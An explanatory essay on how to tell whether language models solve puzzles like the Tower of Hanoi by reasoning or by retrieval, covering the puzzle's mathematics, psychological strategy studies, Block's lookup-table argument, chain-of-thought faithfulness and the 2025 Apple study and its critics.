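# Pattern Matching or Problem-Solving? How to Tell Whether a Language Model Reasons or Retrieves

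## The Tower of Hanoi and the dispute about language models

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, solve many logic puzzles correctly, and researchers disagree about how they do it. A model might recall a solution from its training text, apply many narrow rules of thumb, or work out a solution from the puzzle's rules, using a method that would work equally well on a case nobody has written down. Since 2025, much of the debate has focused on one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. The French mathematician Édouard Lucas published it in 1883, and programming teachers have long used it to explain recursion.

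### How a language model produces an answer

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. To make a language model, developers train a network on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict each token (a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol) from the tokens before it. After each prediction, a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This stage, called pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Most leading models are transformers, a network design with an "attention" mechanism that lets the model use relevant earlier tokens when it processes each token.

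Pre-training favours correct predictions, however the network produces them. If the training text contains a worked solution to a puzzle, a network can predict the second half from the first if it has memorised the page or if it has learned the rules and how to apply them. Telling the two apart therefore requires experiments.

A trained model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. In 2022 researchers found that models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt contained examples of written-out reasoning, or just an instruction to think step by step. The intermediate text became known as a chain of thought. The journalist John Pavlus recounts this history in a July 2026 essay for Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*,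 and dates the next step to 2024, with OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought without being prompted to, mostly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as maths or programming tasks, and the training strengthens whatever tends to produce answers that pass the check.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then forced an interpretation of each line to fit that answer. A reasoning model went through the riddle line by line, compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as possible answers, and chose the coffee bean.

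A model's chain of thought may not record how it got its answer. In a thought experiment by researchers at Bar-Ilan University, retold in TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale*, someone solving a problem at a blackboard loses all memory every ten seconds and may write a single word on the board before each lapse. The words help the person towards the solution, but none of them records the thinking of the previous ten seconds. Quanta Magazine reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct intermediate text with incorrect or irrelevant text and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps in the chains of thought of open-source reasoning models had minimal effect on the answers to maths questions. So a chain of thought that recites the textbook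 method for a puzzle is weak evidence that the model used it.

### The puzzle and its shortest solution

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes. At the start, all the disks are stacked on one peg, from the largest at the bottom to the smallest on top. The player must transfer the whole stack to another peg, moving one disk at a time, always taking the top disk of a peg, and never placing a disk on a smaller one.

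The standard solution is recursive, meaning that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller copies of it. The stack starts on peg A and must end on peg C, with peg B as a spare. The largest disk cannot move to C while any smaller disk is on A or C. So the player first transfers the *n* − 1 smaller disks to B, then moves the largest disk to C, then transfers the smaller disks from B to C. Each transfer is a Tower of Hanoi with one disk fewer, and the player solves it the same way, until there is only a single disk to move.

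Let T(*n*) be the number of moves this takes. Two transfers of *n* − 1 disks and one move of the largest disk give

T(*n*) = 2T(*n* − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1.

Adding one to both sides gives T(*n*) + 1 = 2(T(*n* − 1) + 1). So T(*n*) + 1 is 2 for one disk and doubles with every extra disk. It therefore equals 2^*n*, and T(*n*) = 2^*n* − 1.

*Generalizations of the Hanoi Towers Problem* gives a short proof that no solution is shorter than the recursive one. The largest disk must move at least once. Before its first move, all the smaller disks must be stacked on one other peg, because the largest disk has to be alone on its peg and needs an empty peg to move to. Stacking them there is a complete transfer of *n* − 1 disks. After the largest disk's last move, the smaller disks must be transferred again to join it. Any solution therefore needs at least twice the minimum for *n* − 1 disks, plus one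 move for the largest disk, and the recursive method uses exactly that many. The minimum is 7 moves for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

These are the seven moves for three disks, with disk 1 the smallest. The last three columns list the disks on each peg after the move, from bottom to top.

| Move | Disk | From → to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A → C | 3, 2 | – | 1 |
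| 2 | 2 | A → B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | C → B | 3 | 2, 1 | – |
| 4 | 3 | A → C | – | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | B → A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | B → C | 1 | – | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | A → C | – | – | 3, 2, 1 |

Moves 1 to 3 transfer the two smaller disks to B, move 4 transfers the largest disk to the target peg, and moves 5 to 7 put the two smaller disks on top of it.

### A second method with the same moves

In the table, disk 1, the smallest, moves on every odd-numbered turn and always goes round the pegs in the same direction, from A to C to B to A and then to C again. Allouche and Shallit (2009), in *The Tower of Hanoi and Finite Automata*, describe an iterative method, credited in the literature to Lucas's nephew Raoul Olive, that uses these regularities. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disk one peg round the circle, always in the same direction. On even-numbered moves, the player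 makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. Of the two pegs that do not hold it, the smaller top disk moves to the other peg. The smallest disk moves first to the goal peg if the number of disks is odd, and to the spare peg if it is even.

This reproduces the recursive solution because the smallest disk has to move every other turn, always in the same direction. A shortest solution never moves the same disk twice in a row, since one move would do for both. It also never makes two consecutive moves without the smallest disk, because the only legal second move would put the disk just moved back where it came from. The smallest disk therefore moves every other turn. Its constant direction follows from the recursion. When a stack of *k* disks goes from one peg to another, disk *k* moves directly, while the *k* − 1 disks above it go by way of the third peg, in two steps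 round the circle the opposite way. Each disk therefore circles in the opposite direction to the disk one size larger. Herter and Rote (2016), in *Loopless Gray Code Enumeration and the Tower of Bucharest*, state the general result that all odd-numbered disks circulate one way and all even-numbered disks the other.

The two methods make different demands on memory. Someone using the recursive method has to suspend one goal while pursuing another. To move disk 10, for example, they must first clear disk 9, which requires first clearing disk 8. *Cognitive Modeling* (Goldwater, 2010), a set of lecture slides on models of human problem-solving, describes the store of unfinished goals as a goal stack. The last goal added is the first removed, and the stack gets deeper as the number of disks grows. The iterative method needs no such stack. The player has to remember only the direction and whether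 the turn is odd or even, but must be able to see the pegs, because on even-numbered turns the move depends on which top disk is smaller. A language model that only lists moves can't see the pegs, so to use the iterative method it must either write out the position as it goes or reconstruct it from the moves so far.

A player can even solve the puzzle without looking at the disks. Allouche and Shallit note that the binary digits of a move's number determine the move, and that working it out takes a fixed amount of memory for any number of disks. Part of the rule can be checked against the table. The number of the disk that moves is one more than the number of times 2 divides the move number, so disk 3 moves on move 4 and disk 2 on move 6.

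Nested goals, Olive's alternation, binary arithmetic and memorisation can thus all produce the same correct list of moves. Psychologists encountered this problem long before anyone tested a language model. Goldwater recounts that Herbert Simon analysed the puzzle in 1975 and identified four classes of strategy, including rote learning, that differ in how much processing they need and how well they carry over to more disks.

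### Why researchers use it, and what spoils it

The puzzle became central to the debate in 2025, when a team at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to near zero beyond a certain number of disks. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons for testing with puzzles of this kind. The experimenter can raise the difficulty in small steps by adding disks while the logic stays the same. The rules fit in a few sentences, so a failure cannot come from missing knowledge. A simple simulator can check every move and show where a solution first goes wrong.

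They also say that their puzzles avoid contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. This is hard to accept for the Tower of Hanoi, which Herter and Rote call the standard textbook example of recursion. In an essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly, a programmer points out that hundreds of code repositories, forum answers and online tutorials must contain solutions. The programmer also asked Qwen3-30B, a reasoning model small enough for a laptop, for a program that solves the puzzle, and it wrote one that worked. But most of what is on the web is the method and the solutions for a few disks. A page that prints all 32,767 moves for fifteen disks must be much rarer, and a model that lists them correctly has at least carried out a procedure, wherever the procedure came from.

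Partly for this reason, researchers also use other planning puzzles. In Blocksworld, the player rearranges stacks of blocks to match a given layout and may move only the top block of a stack. Finding a reasonably short plan is easy, but finding the shortest is computationally hard in general. The player also has many more options at each step than in the Tower of Hanoi.

In the version of River Crossing that Shojaee and colleagues used, several actors, each with an agent, must all cross a river in one small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Some combinations of group size and boat size have no solution, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) faults the Apple tests for including such cases.

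### The dispute

On one view, language models that seem to reason are completing familiar patterns, and they fail as problems move away from the cases in their training text. Kambhampati defends a cautious version of this view. He told Quanta Magazine that his working hypothesis is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this account, the chain of thought works like mumbling to jog one's memory, because it adds text to the model's input that makes a suitable continuation more likely. More training examples let the models get further before they fail, but he thinks that most of the time they are probably not learning the algorithm. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is blunter. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he presents reasoning models as the latest effort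 to save language models from their built-in limits, and he links the Apple findings to criticisms he has made of deep learning since 2018.

The opposing view holds that the models have learned real procedures but, like people, carry them out unreliably. The O'Reilly author knows the algorithm and still expects to get lost somewhere in the 32,767 moves that fifteen disks require. A slip at move 400 would not show that the player had only memorised the first 399. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) adds that models which failed to list the moves for large stacks could write a correct recursive program for fifteen disks. This is good evidence that they had the method, but it does little to rule out retrieval, since the tutorials contain exactly this program.

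The two sides often explain the same observation differently. According to the *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, models may make more than a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi yet struggle with planning problems that have much shorter solutions. The *Comment* attributes this to the difficulty of each decision, since every Hanoi move is trivial while puzzles like Blocksworld require a real choice at every step. A sceptic would answer that the Tower of Hanoi is all over the web, so models could be retrieving its solution. Both explanations fit, and choosing between them would require varying familiarity and difficulty separately.

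Success on harder problems has not settled the dispute. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Two months later, the researchers whom Pavlus interviewed for Quanta Magazine still disagreed as much as before. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model reasons "like a human would". He called the Apple results wrong and blamed a training quirk in now-obsolete models, which he said GPT-5.5 and its successors do not have. Kambhampati did not dispute the mathematical result ("We are in wondrous times") but rejected Bubeck's explanation. Outsiders cannot easily judge between them because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a rewritten summary instead. Anybody with access to the newer models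 can test Bubeck's claim about them, but the essay gives no figures for it.

Some of the disagreement is over the word "reasoning", which Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, would do without. He told Quanta Magazine that people want an AI system that can apply an algorithm reliably, whatever they call that ability. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute also wants the system to get the right answer for the right reason, because a user who has only seen right answers cannot tell which new problems to trust the system with.

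## What separates solving from retrieving

"Pattern matching" and "reasoning" are coarse labels for what a language model may be doing with a puzzle. Suppose one model has memorised the seven moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, and another has memorised the recursive method. Both depend on memory, but only the second can go on to solve the puzzle with four disks. It is easier to test for five more specific possibilities: the model recalls a stored answer, fills in a template, combines heuristics, recalls and executes a known algorithm, or devises a method from the rules.

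### Five ways to produce the right moves

A model that recalls a stored answer to the three-disk Tower of Hanoi reproduces the seven moves from its training text. A template is a stored answer with gaps. It might fix the order of the seven moves but leave the peg names open, so that the model can fill in "left, middle, right" or "X, Y, Z" as the question requires. The same template also works for a tower that starts on the middle peg, but it doesn't work for four disks because it has only seven moves.

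Heuristics work in more cases. In *Adaptive Selection of Problem Solving Strategies*, Fum and Del Missier describe a player who relies on two: never move the same disk twice in a row, and never move the smallest disk back to the peg it has just left. Neither rule refers to the goal, but on the standard puzzle they determine every move after the first. The smallest disk has to move every other turn, always in the same direction around the circle of pegs, as in Olive's iterative method. A player who makes no mistakes finds the shortest solution if the first move is in the right direction, but builds the tower on the wrong peg if it isn't.

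From other starting positions, the same two rules are not guaranteed to solve the puzzle. If disk 1 starts on peg A and disk 2 on peg B, a player can move disk 2 to C, disk 1 to B, disk 2 to A, disk 1 to C, disk 2 to B and disk 1 to A. Every move obeys both rules, yet the six moves return the disks to where they started. An algorithm therefore differs from heuristics in the range of cases its rules are certain to solve, and a test that uses only cases where the rules are certain to work will not reveal the difference.

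A model may have learned an algorithm from a tutorial, in which case it only has to execute the algorithm, not devise it. Goldwater recounts a 1979 study by Yuichiro Anzai and Herbert Simon of one person who attempted the five-disk puzzle four times. At first she showed little sign of a strategy beyond not backtracking and not moving the same disk twice in a row. By the third attempt she was setting nested sub-goals for single disks, and in the fourth her sub-goals were for whole pyramids of disks. By then she was also executing a method she already had. The five possibilities therefore describe how a particular answer was produced, and the same person or model may produce answers in different ways on different occasions.

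### Simon's equivalent skills

Simon's *The Functional Equivalence of Problem Solving Skills* (1975) compared strategies for solving the puzzle. McAllister's *Problem Solving and Beginning Programming* (1985) counts four or five of them. Some rely on understanding the puzzle's structure, some on regularities in the sequence of moves, and one on memory of a past solution. They can all produce the same moves, but Simon later observed, in a remark McAllister quotes, that they need different concepts and different checks of the board.

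Simon considered goal recursion, the nested method from the previous section, the best strategy. Welsh and Huizinga (2005) explain in *Tower of Hanoi disk-transfer task* that a player who uses it only has to remember which goal comes next and doesn't have to keep looking at the disks. The perceptual strategies work from what the player sees. In the simplest, the player finds the next disk that belongs on the goal peg, clears the smaller disks off it and then off the goal peg, moves the disk and starts again. These instructions don't specify where the cleared disks should go. Fum and Del Missier found that following them literally can trap the player in a loop, because clearing one peg blocks the other. They had to add a list of pending sub-goals to make the strategy work, and even then it did not generally find the shortest solution.

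Strategies for solving the Tower of Hanoi differ in which changes to the problem they can handle. Rote memory fails when someone adds a disk. The alternating pattern of moves works for any number of disks but assumes they start in a single tower. A perceptual strategy works from any starting position, as long as the player can see the board. Goal recursion works for any number of disks and adapts to other starting positions.

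In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system: what it computes and why, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that runs them. Simon's strategies are the same at the first level, at least for the standard puzzle, but differ at the second. Whether a model solves or retrieves is also a question about the second level, but a list of correct moves is direct evidence only about the first.

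Behaviour can still give clues to the algorithm. Welsh and Huizinga cite a 1995 experiment in which people's pauses and errors followed the recursive cycles of the solution. We would expect this from goal recursion, since the player has the most to plan just before moving a large sub-tower, whereas the alternating pattern takes about the same effort at every step.

Such clues often fit several strategies. Fum and Del Missier gave 34 students eight four-disk problems, each with a shortest solution of 15 moves, and asked some for the fewest moves and others for the fastest time. They ran computer models of several strategies and compared the models' surplus moves with the students'. Among students who aimed for few moves, the perceptual strategy fitted the data on all eight trials. But a strategy with limited look-ahead also fitted five of them, and a model based on memory for goals fitted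 four, so the number of surplus moves often could not identify the strategy. Among students who aimed for speed, the look-ahead strategy fitted best, on seven of the eight trials. The sample was small and the comparison used only surplus moves, so the evidence that the instructions changed the students' strategy is suggestive at most.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block attacks a general form of the view that a system which always gives the right response is solving the problem, however it works. He considers the proposal that conversational intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one party's replies make sense. They might use the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. The list is finite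 because there is a limit to how much anyone can type in an hour. When the user types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that open with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. After the user's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

The machine would reply sensibly whatever the user typed, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every clever reply. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He claims only that some ways of producing the behaviour disqualify it as intelligent. A machine need not think as people do, and Block accepts that Martians with quite different mental machinery could be intelligent.

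One objection to Block's argument is that the table could never exist, and his own arithmetic supports it. If there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation uses a hundred of them, the table needs 10^1500 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, so a machine only has to be logically possible to refute it.

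This is a fair answer to a definition, but size can still help someone find out whether a real system is looking things up. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports two proposals of this kind. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot hold that a conversational test of thinking need only work in the actual world, where nobody can build or search the table. David Dowe and Alan Hájek would require the program to be of reasonable size, which is possible only if it compresses what it knows about the world. Block considers a similar amendment, which requires the system to avoid an exponential explosion of search, and points out that anyone who adds it concedes that internal processing matters. I think he is right, but the concession is not a problem for a researcher.

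McDermott himself objects that the table need not come from people who think up replies. A programmer could in principle start with a program that models a mind and "optimise" it mechanically into a table. If we granted the program mental states, it would then be hard to deny them to the table. As a small example, someone could run the recursive Tower of Hanoi program for every size up to 20 disks and save the output. The table would contain the results of real solving, all done before anyone asked a question. But the lookup itself would involve no solving, and it would fail at 21 disks, where the program would still work.

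### How large a table the Tower of Hanoi needs

The argument that a lookup table would be too large is weak for the standard Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The table needs only one solution for each number of disks, and these solutions overlap. The shortest solution for 20 disks starts by moving the top 19 to another peg, which starts by moving the top 18, and so on. A single list of 1,048,575 moves therefore covers every tower of up to 20 disks, with the pegs renamed where necessary.

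Psychologists met the same difficulty with people. Fum and Del Missier warn that when participants repeat one problem many times, their improvement may come from rote memory, and the remedy is to vary the start and the goal. The number of possible problems then grows very fast with the number of disks. Since the rules fix the order of the disks on each peg, listing the peg that each disk is on fully describes a position. McAllister writes the positions of four disks as four digits, from 1111 for a tower on the first peg to 3333 for a tower on the third. With *n* disks, each digit can take three values, so there are 3^*n* positions. Any position can be the start or the goal, which gives 3^*n* × 3^*n* = 9^*n* pairs.

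| Disks | Positions (3^*n*) | Start and goal pairs (9^*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 10 | 59,049 | about 3.5 billion |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | about 1.2 × 10^19 |

If a model's training text contained ten trillion different 20-disk problems with their answers, it would cover less than a millionth of the pairs. Counting problems as the same when they differ only in the names of the pegs or the direction of the solution would reduce the number of distinct problems by a factor of about 12, which makes no practical difference.

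The calculation depends on varying the goal as well as the start. If the goal is always a tower on the same peg, a table can store only the next move for each of the 3.5 billion positions. Three bits are enough to record a move from one peg to another, so the table takes about 1.3 gigabytes and would fit on a phone. A table of the same kind that covers every goal takes more than four billion gigabytes.

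Random pairs thus rule out a stored answer for each problem, but not heuristics, which take up almost no space. They can, however, expose a model that applies the textbook recipe regardless of the problem. Suppose disk 3 is on A, disks 1 and 2 are on C, and the player must swap them. The textbook recipe moves the two small disks to B, disk 3 to C and the small disks to A, which takes 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 moves. Moving disk 3 to B, the small disks to A and then disk 3 to C takes only 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. The recipe misses this solution because it never moves the largest disk twice, which never saves moves in the standard puzzle.

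### Does carrying out a known method count?

A model that uses the recursive method to work out the moves for a fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi may have retrieved the method, even though it computes the moves. One tradition in psychology would say that such a model has no problem to solve, because a problem exists only while there is a barrier between the given state and the goal. Practice can remove that barrier, and *Self-Explanations and Thinking Aloud in the Tower of Hanoi Problem* notes that some researchers for this reason class the puzzle as a test of planning or of executive functions. It cites a 2005 experiment in which John Anderson and colleagues trained people in one of Simon's perceptual strategies on five-disk tasks that took 28 moves. After two days, all of them could solve the tasks almost flawlessly. Training on hundreds of tutorials may remove the barrier for a model in the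 same way.

There is also a good case that applying a learned method counts as solving. A child who divides one unfamiliar number by another has solved the exercise without having invented long division. Block's argument supports this too. He says that if designers equip a machine with general principles of learning and problem-solving, the intelligence it exhibits is its own, just as people's intelligence is their own although their parents helped to produce it. He contrasts this with Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other, so that none of his brilliant moves are his own. A model that executes the recursive method has no such source to copy from and must produce each move itself.

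The second argument seems better to me for an individual puzzle, because correctly executing a known algorithm is a way of solving it. But that gives little reason to expect the model to succeed on a puzzle for which nobody has published a method. Claims about reasoning in general usually imply that it would, so they need separate evidence that the model can find a method.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, May 2026), a guide for researchers, draws the boundaries differently, dividing correct answers among memorisation, comprehension and reasoning. Memorisation reproduces earlier text almost word for word and usually fails after small changes of wording. Comprehension relies on learned associations that survive a paraphrase. In the guide's example, a model asked where Sammy might go to find people can choose "populated areas" from five options by word association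 alone. Reasoning is a search through intermediate steps. A system begins with an input *x*, produces a first state *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), and continues with *s*ₜ = *f*ₜ(*s*ₜ₋₁) until a test *H*(*x*, *s*ₜ) shows that it has reached the goal. Both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop must depend on the input and on the states along the way.

Olive's method is reasoning by this formal definition, because the move on every second turn depends on which top disk is smaller, and the player stops when the tower is complete. But the guide suggests that a model which has seen 10,000 school maths questions may answer the next one by something like muscle memory, and it counts that as comprehension. A model trained on many Hanoi tutorials therefore seems to be doing both reasoning and comprehension. The two can overlap because the formal definition concerns the computation while the maths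 example concerns the model's history, and a familiar method can still require a long computation that depends on the input.

The guide's term "comprehension" is also very broad. It includes grokking, in which a network fits its training examples and only much later begins to succeed on examples held back from training. A network that has learned an exact rule through grokking has learned much more than a template. "Reasoning" covers both executing an algorithm and devising one. The five possibilities distinguish these cases.

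### What behaviour can show

Systematicity is the easiest of the older criteria to apply to puzzles. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that mental abilities are linked, so that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A traveller who has memorised a phrase book, by contrast, may know one sentence and not the other. They thought that the neural networks of the time did not explain why abilities are linked in this way. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player who can move three disks from peg A to peg C should also be able to move them from B to A, and a player who can solve the puzzle from the start should be able to finish it from any position along the way.

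A model that only recalls stored answers fails this test, but one that uses templates passes the part that only renames the pegs. People don't pass all of it either. Welsh and Huizinga mention earlier work in which participants kept making the same errors on a series of problems where the longer ones contained the shorter, which suggests they had not noticed the connection. So a single failure of systematicity is weak evidence that a model only retrieves. The evidence would be stronger if the model's failures depended on what is common in the training text.

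*On the Measure of Intelligence* (François Chollet, 2019) separates having a method from finding one by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account the knowledge built into a system and the experience it has had. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much of it as they like with enough data or programming. A ten-line program solves the Tower of Hanoi perfectly and will never learn anything else. This definition is hard to apply to language models. Outsiders rarely know how much Hanoi material a model has trained on, so they cannot say how efficiently it learned. In response, Chollet designed ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles meant to be new to whoever takes the test. New puzzles make it harder to succeed by retrieving stored answers, but Nwadike and colleagues point out that a correct final grid still reveals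 little about the procedure that produced it.

Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" is harder to test than exact retrieval as it stands. A model that retrieves exactly should succeed on stored problems and fail on others. One that retrieves approximately can also solve similar problems, with accuracy falling as problems become less like the training text. But accuracy would also fall in this way if a model had learned a real algorithm and executed it less reliably in unfamiliar settings, as people often do. The hypothesis becomes testable once someone specifies in advance what makes two problems alike. If likeness means shared wording, the model should do worse when a puzzle is reworded and should miss a changed rule when the rest of the wording stays the same. If likeness means shared logical structure, approximate retrieval starts to look like recognising a type of problem and applying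 a known method to it.

### Mistakes and underlying ability

All of these criteria must account for mistakes. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it, which suffers from distraction and limited memory. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in 2020. He argued that a machine, like a person, may fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, and that fair comparisons should place people and machines under similar constraints.

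When asked to solve problems in the fewest moves, Fum and Del Missier's students found the shortest solution only 12% of the time, but they attempted fewer than one illegal move per problem on average. They plainly understood the rules, which someone who saw only the 12% might have doubted.

The distinction between competence and performance can also be used to excuse any failure. Anyone who blames a failure on performance should therefore name the limit responsible and predict what will happen without it. If a model fails at fifteen disks because it has run out of space for its answer, it should succeed when it has more space or can give a shorter form of answer. If it fails because it loses track of the disks, it should improve when it writes out their position after every move. The section on carrying out a known method over thousands of moves describes tests of this kind. If the model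 still fails after all such remedies, that is evidence against competence.

Block notes that to say what a mind could do with unlimited memory, we have to separate its memory from the mechanisms that use it, which may be impossible. This is a concern for language models because the same weights hold both remembered text and learned procedures. An experimenter can give a model more room to write, but cannot simply enlarge its memory and leave everything else unchanged.

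### Mechanisms, and two meanings of "causal"

If the method matters and behaviour alone can't identify it, researchers can look inside the network. In 2025, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz proposed three levels of understanding that can be recognised by a network's internal organisation. At the first level, the network has an internal feature that responds to the same thing under many descriptions. At the second, it connects features into facts about the world and keeps track of changes. At the third, it replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact circuit that captures the principle connecting them. For the Tower of Hanoi, these might be a feature for disk 3, a record of which peg disk 3 is on, and a circuit that computes the next move from the positions of the disks.

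This is the kind of evidence that Block's argument requires. But a network may contain both a neat circuit and many shortcuts, so a researcher who finds the circuit still has to show that it caused a given answer.

"Causal" has two meanings in this debate that are easy to confuse. The first concerns the causal knowledge a model may have about the puzzle, such as that moving disk 3 off disk 4 frees disk 4 to move, or what would have happened if disk 3 had stayed put. Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, explained in the section on tests of causal understanding, sorts this kind of knowledge into levels. The second concerns whether the right internal computation caused the model's answer.

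A system can have information about what moves do without performing a sound computation, and the reverse is also possible. With a complete table of Tower of Hanoi positions, moves and results, someone could look up what any move would change without computing anything about the disks. A program can instead read each move off the binary digits of the move number. Its answers all come from a sound computation, but it has no information about what its moves do to the disks. Nwadike and colleagues rely on a similar distinction when they reject the view that reasoning requires an internal model of the world. They argue that this view conflates the information a system has with the computation it performs.

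Researchers can check a model's written steps for validity and faithfulness. Steps are valid if they follow the rules of the puzzle and are consistent with each other. A simulator can check this for the Tower of Hanoi, but a correct solution recited from memory also passes. Steps are faithful if the model relied on them to reach its answer. To test this, a researcher changes a step that ought to matter and sees whether the answer changes as it should. For example, the researcher might replace a move halfway through a model's list with a different legal move. A model that keeps track of the disks should continue sensibly from the new position, while one that is reciting should continue with the old list and soon attempt an illegal move.

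### What each possibility predicts

The table below shows the results to expect from five kinds of test if a model relies on only one of the possibilities. "New words" means an isomorph, a puzzle with the same structure but different names, and "changed rules" means a puzzle that looks familiar but has a different answer. In an internal intervention, a researcher alters part of the network's activity, such as its record of where the disks are. Source tracing estimates which training documents contributed most to an answer.

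No single column identifies the method. Adding disks will distinguish a stored answer from an algorithm, but it won't show whether the model remembered the algorithm or devised it. Changing the rules and tracing sources are more useful for that. Real models may also mix methods, for example by recalling the recursive algorithm and using heuristics to carry out some of its steps.

| Method | More disks | New words | Changed rules | Internal intervention | Source tracing |
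|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a stored answer | Fails at the first size missing from memory | Fails unless the model recognises the puzzle | Gives the old answer | Altering the record of disk positions has no effect | Points to documents with the same answer |
| Filling in a template | Fails beyond the sizes the template covers | Works if only names change; fails if the wording hides the pattern | Gives the old answer with new names | Altering a name changes that name in the answer and leaves the order of moves alone | Points to the same solution under other names |
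| Combining heuristics | Works on some sizes and positions, with more errors as the rules of thumb conflict | Works where the heuristics depend on structure, fails where they depend on words | Works only where the old rules of thumb still happen to hold | Disabling one component spoils some kinds of move and spares others | Points to many loosely related examples |
| Executing a known algorithm | Works until slips accumulate or space runs out | Works once the model recognises the puzzle | Fails if the model runs the old algorithm unchanged | Altering the record of positions or the current goal changes the next move to match | Points to explanations and programs, with or without the particular answer |
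| Devising a method | Works within the same limits on execution | Works, perhaps after more exploration | Works if the new puzzle is within the model's reach | Altering the record of the rules changes the method itself | Points to general material on puzzles and search, and to no document with the method |

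## Adding disks: the Apple study and its critics

Adding disks is the simplest way to test whether a model has more than a stored answer. When the Apple team did this in 2025, reasoning models' accuracy fell to near zero at about eight disks. Critics replied that the answers were too long, that random token choices had introduced errors, or that some of the puzzles had no solution. In November 2025 the team revised the paper, dropped some of the disputed cases and answered five objections in an appendix.

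### How the tests worked

Shojaee and colleagues turned to puzzles because they found results on maths tests hard to interpret. They compared reasoning models with standard versions of the same models, giving both the same total number of tokens. On MATH-500, a widely used problem set, both did about equally well. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and their lead was larger on the 2025 examination. This may be because long reasoning helps more with harder questions. But human entrants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, while the models scored lower, so the models may have seen some of the 2024 questions in training.

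The team used four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Blocksworld and Checker Jumping. In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers face each other on a row of squares, with one empty square between them, and the player has to swap the two colours. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump over one checker of the other colour, but cannot move back. The shortest solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 24 for four checkers of each colour.

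Most of the comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and between the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The team chose these models because it could read their chains of thought, and added OpenAI's o3-mini where only the final answer mattered. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the team analysed 25 responses from each model at each puzzle size.

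A model had to list all its moves in a fixed format. A simulator then checked each move against the rules and compared the final position with the goal. A single illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but a solution that was longer than necessary counted as correct. The Hanoi prompt included a full solution for three disks to illustrate the format, so a model could copy the answer at that size.

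### Three ranges of difficulty

On the smallest puzzles, standard models were at least as accurate as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate. Both kinds scored zero on the largest puzzles, although the reasoning models reached zero at slightly larger sizes. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Claude with thinking solved five disks almost every time and eight almost never. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks 18.2% of the time, and its accuracy collapsed at nine.

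The team also extracted every complete list of moves from Claude's chains of thought and ran it through the simulator. With up to four disks, Claude tended to find a correct solution early and then consider wrong ones. With five to seven disks, its later lists were somewhat more accurate than its earlier ones. With eight or more, hardly any list was correct, early or late in the chain of thought. In one chain of thought about two disks, Claude wrote the correct three moves and then went over the same list six more times, partly because the goal description seemed to have a gap.

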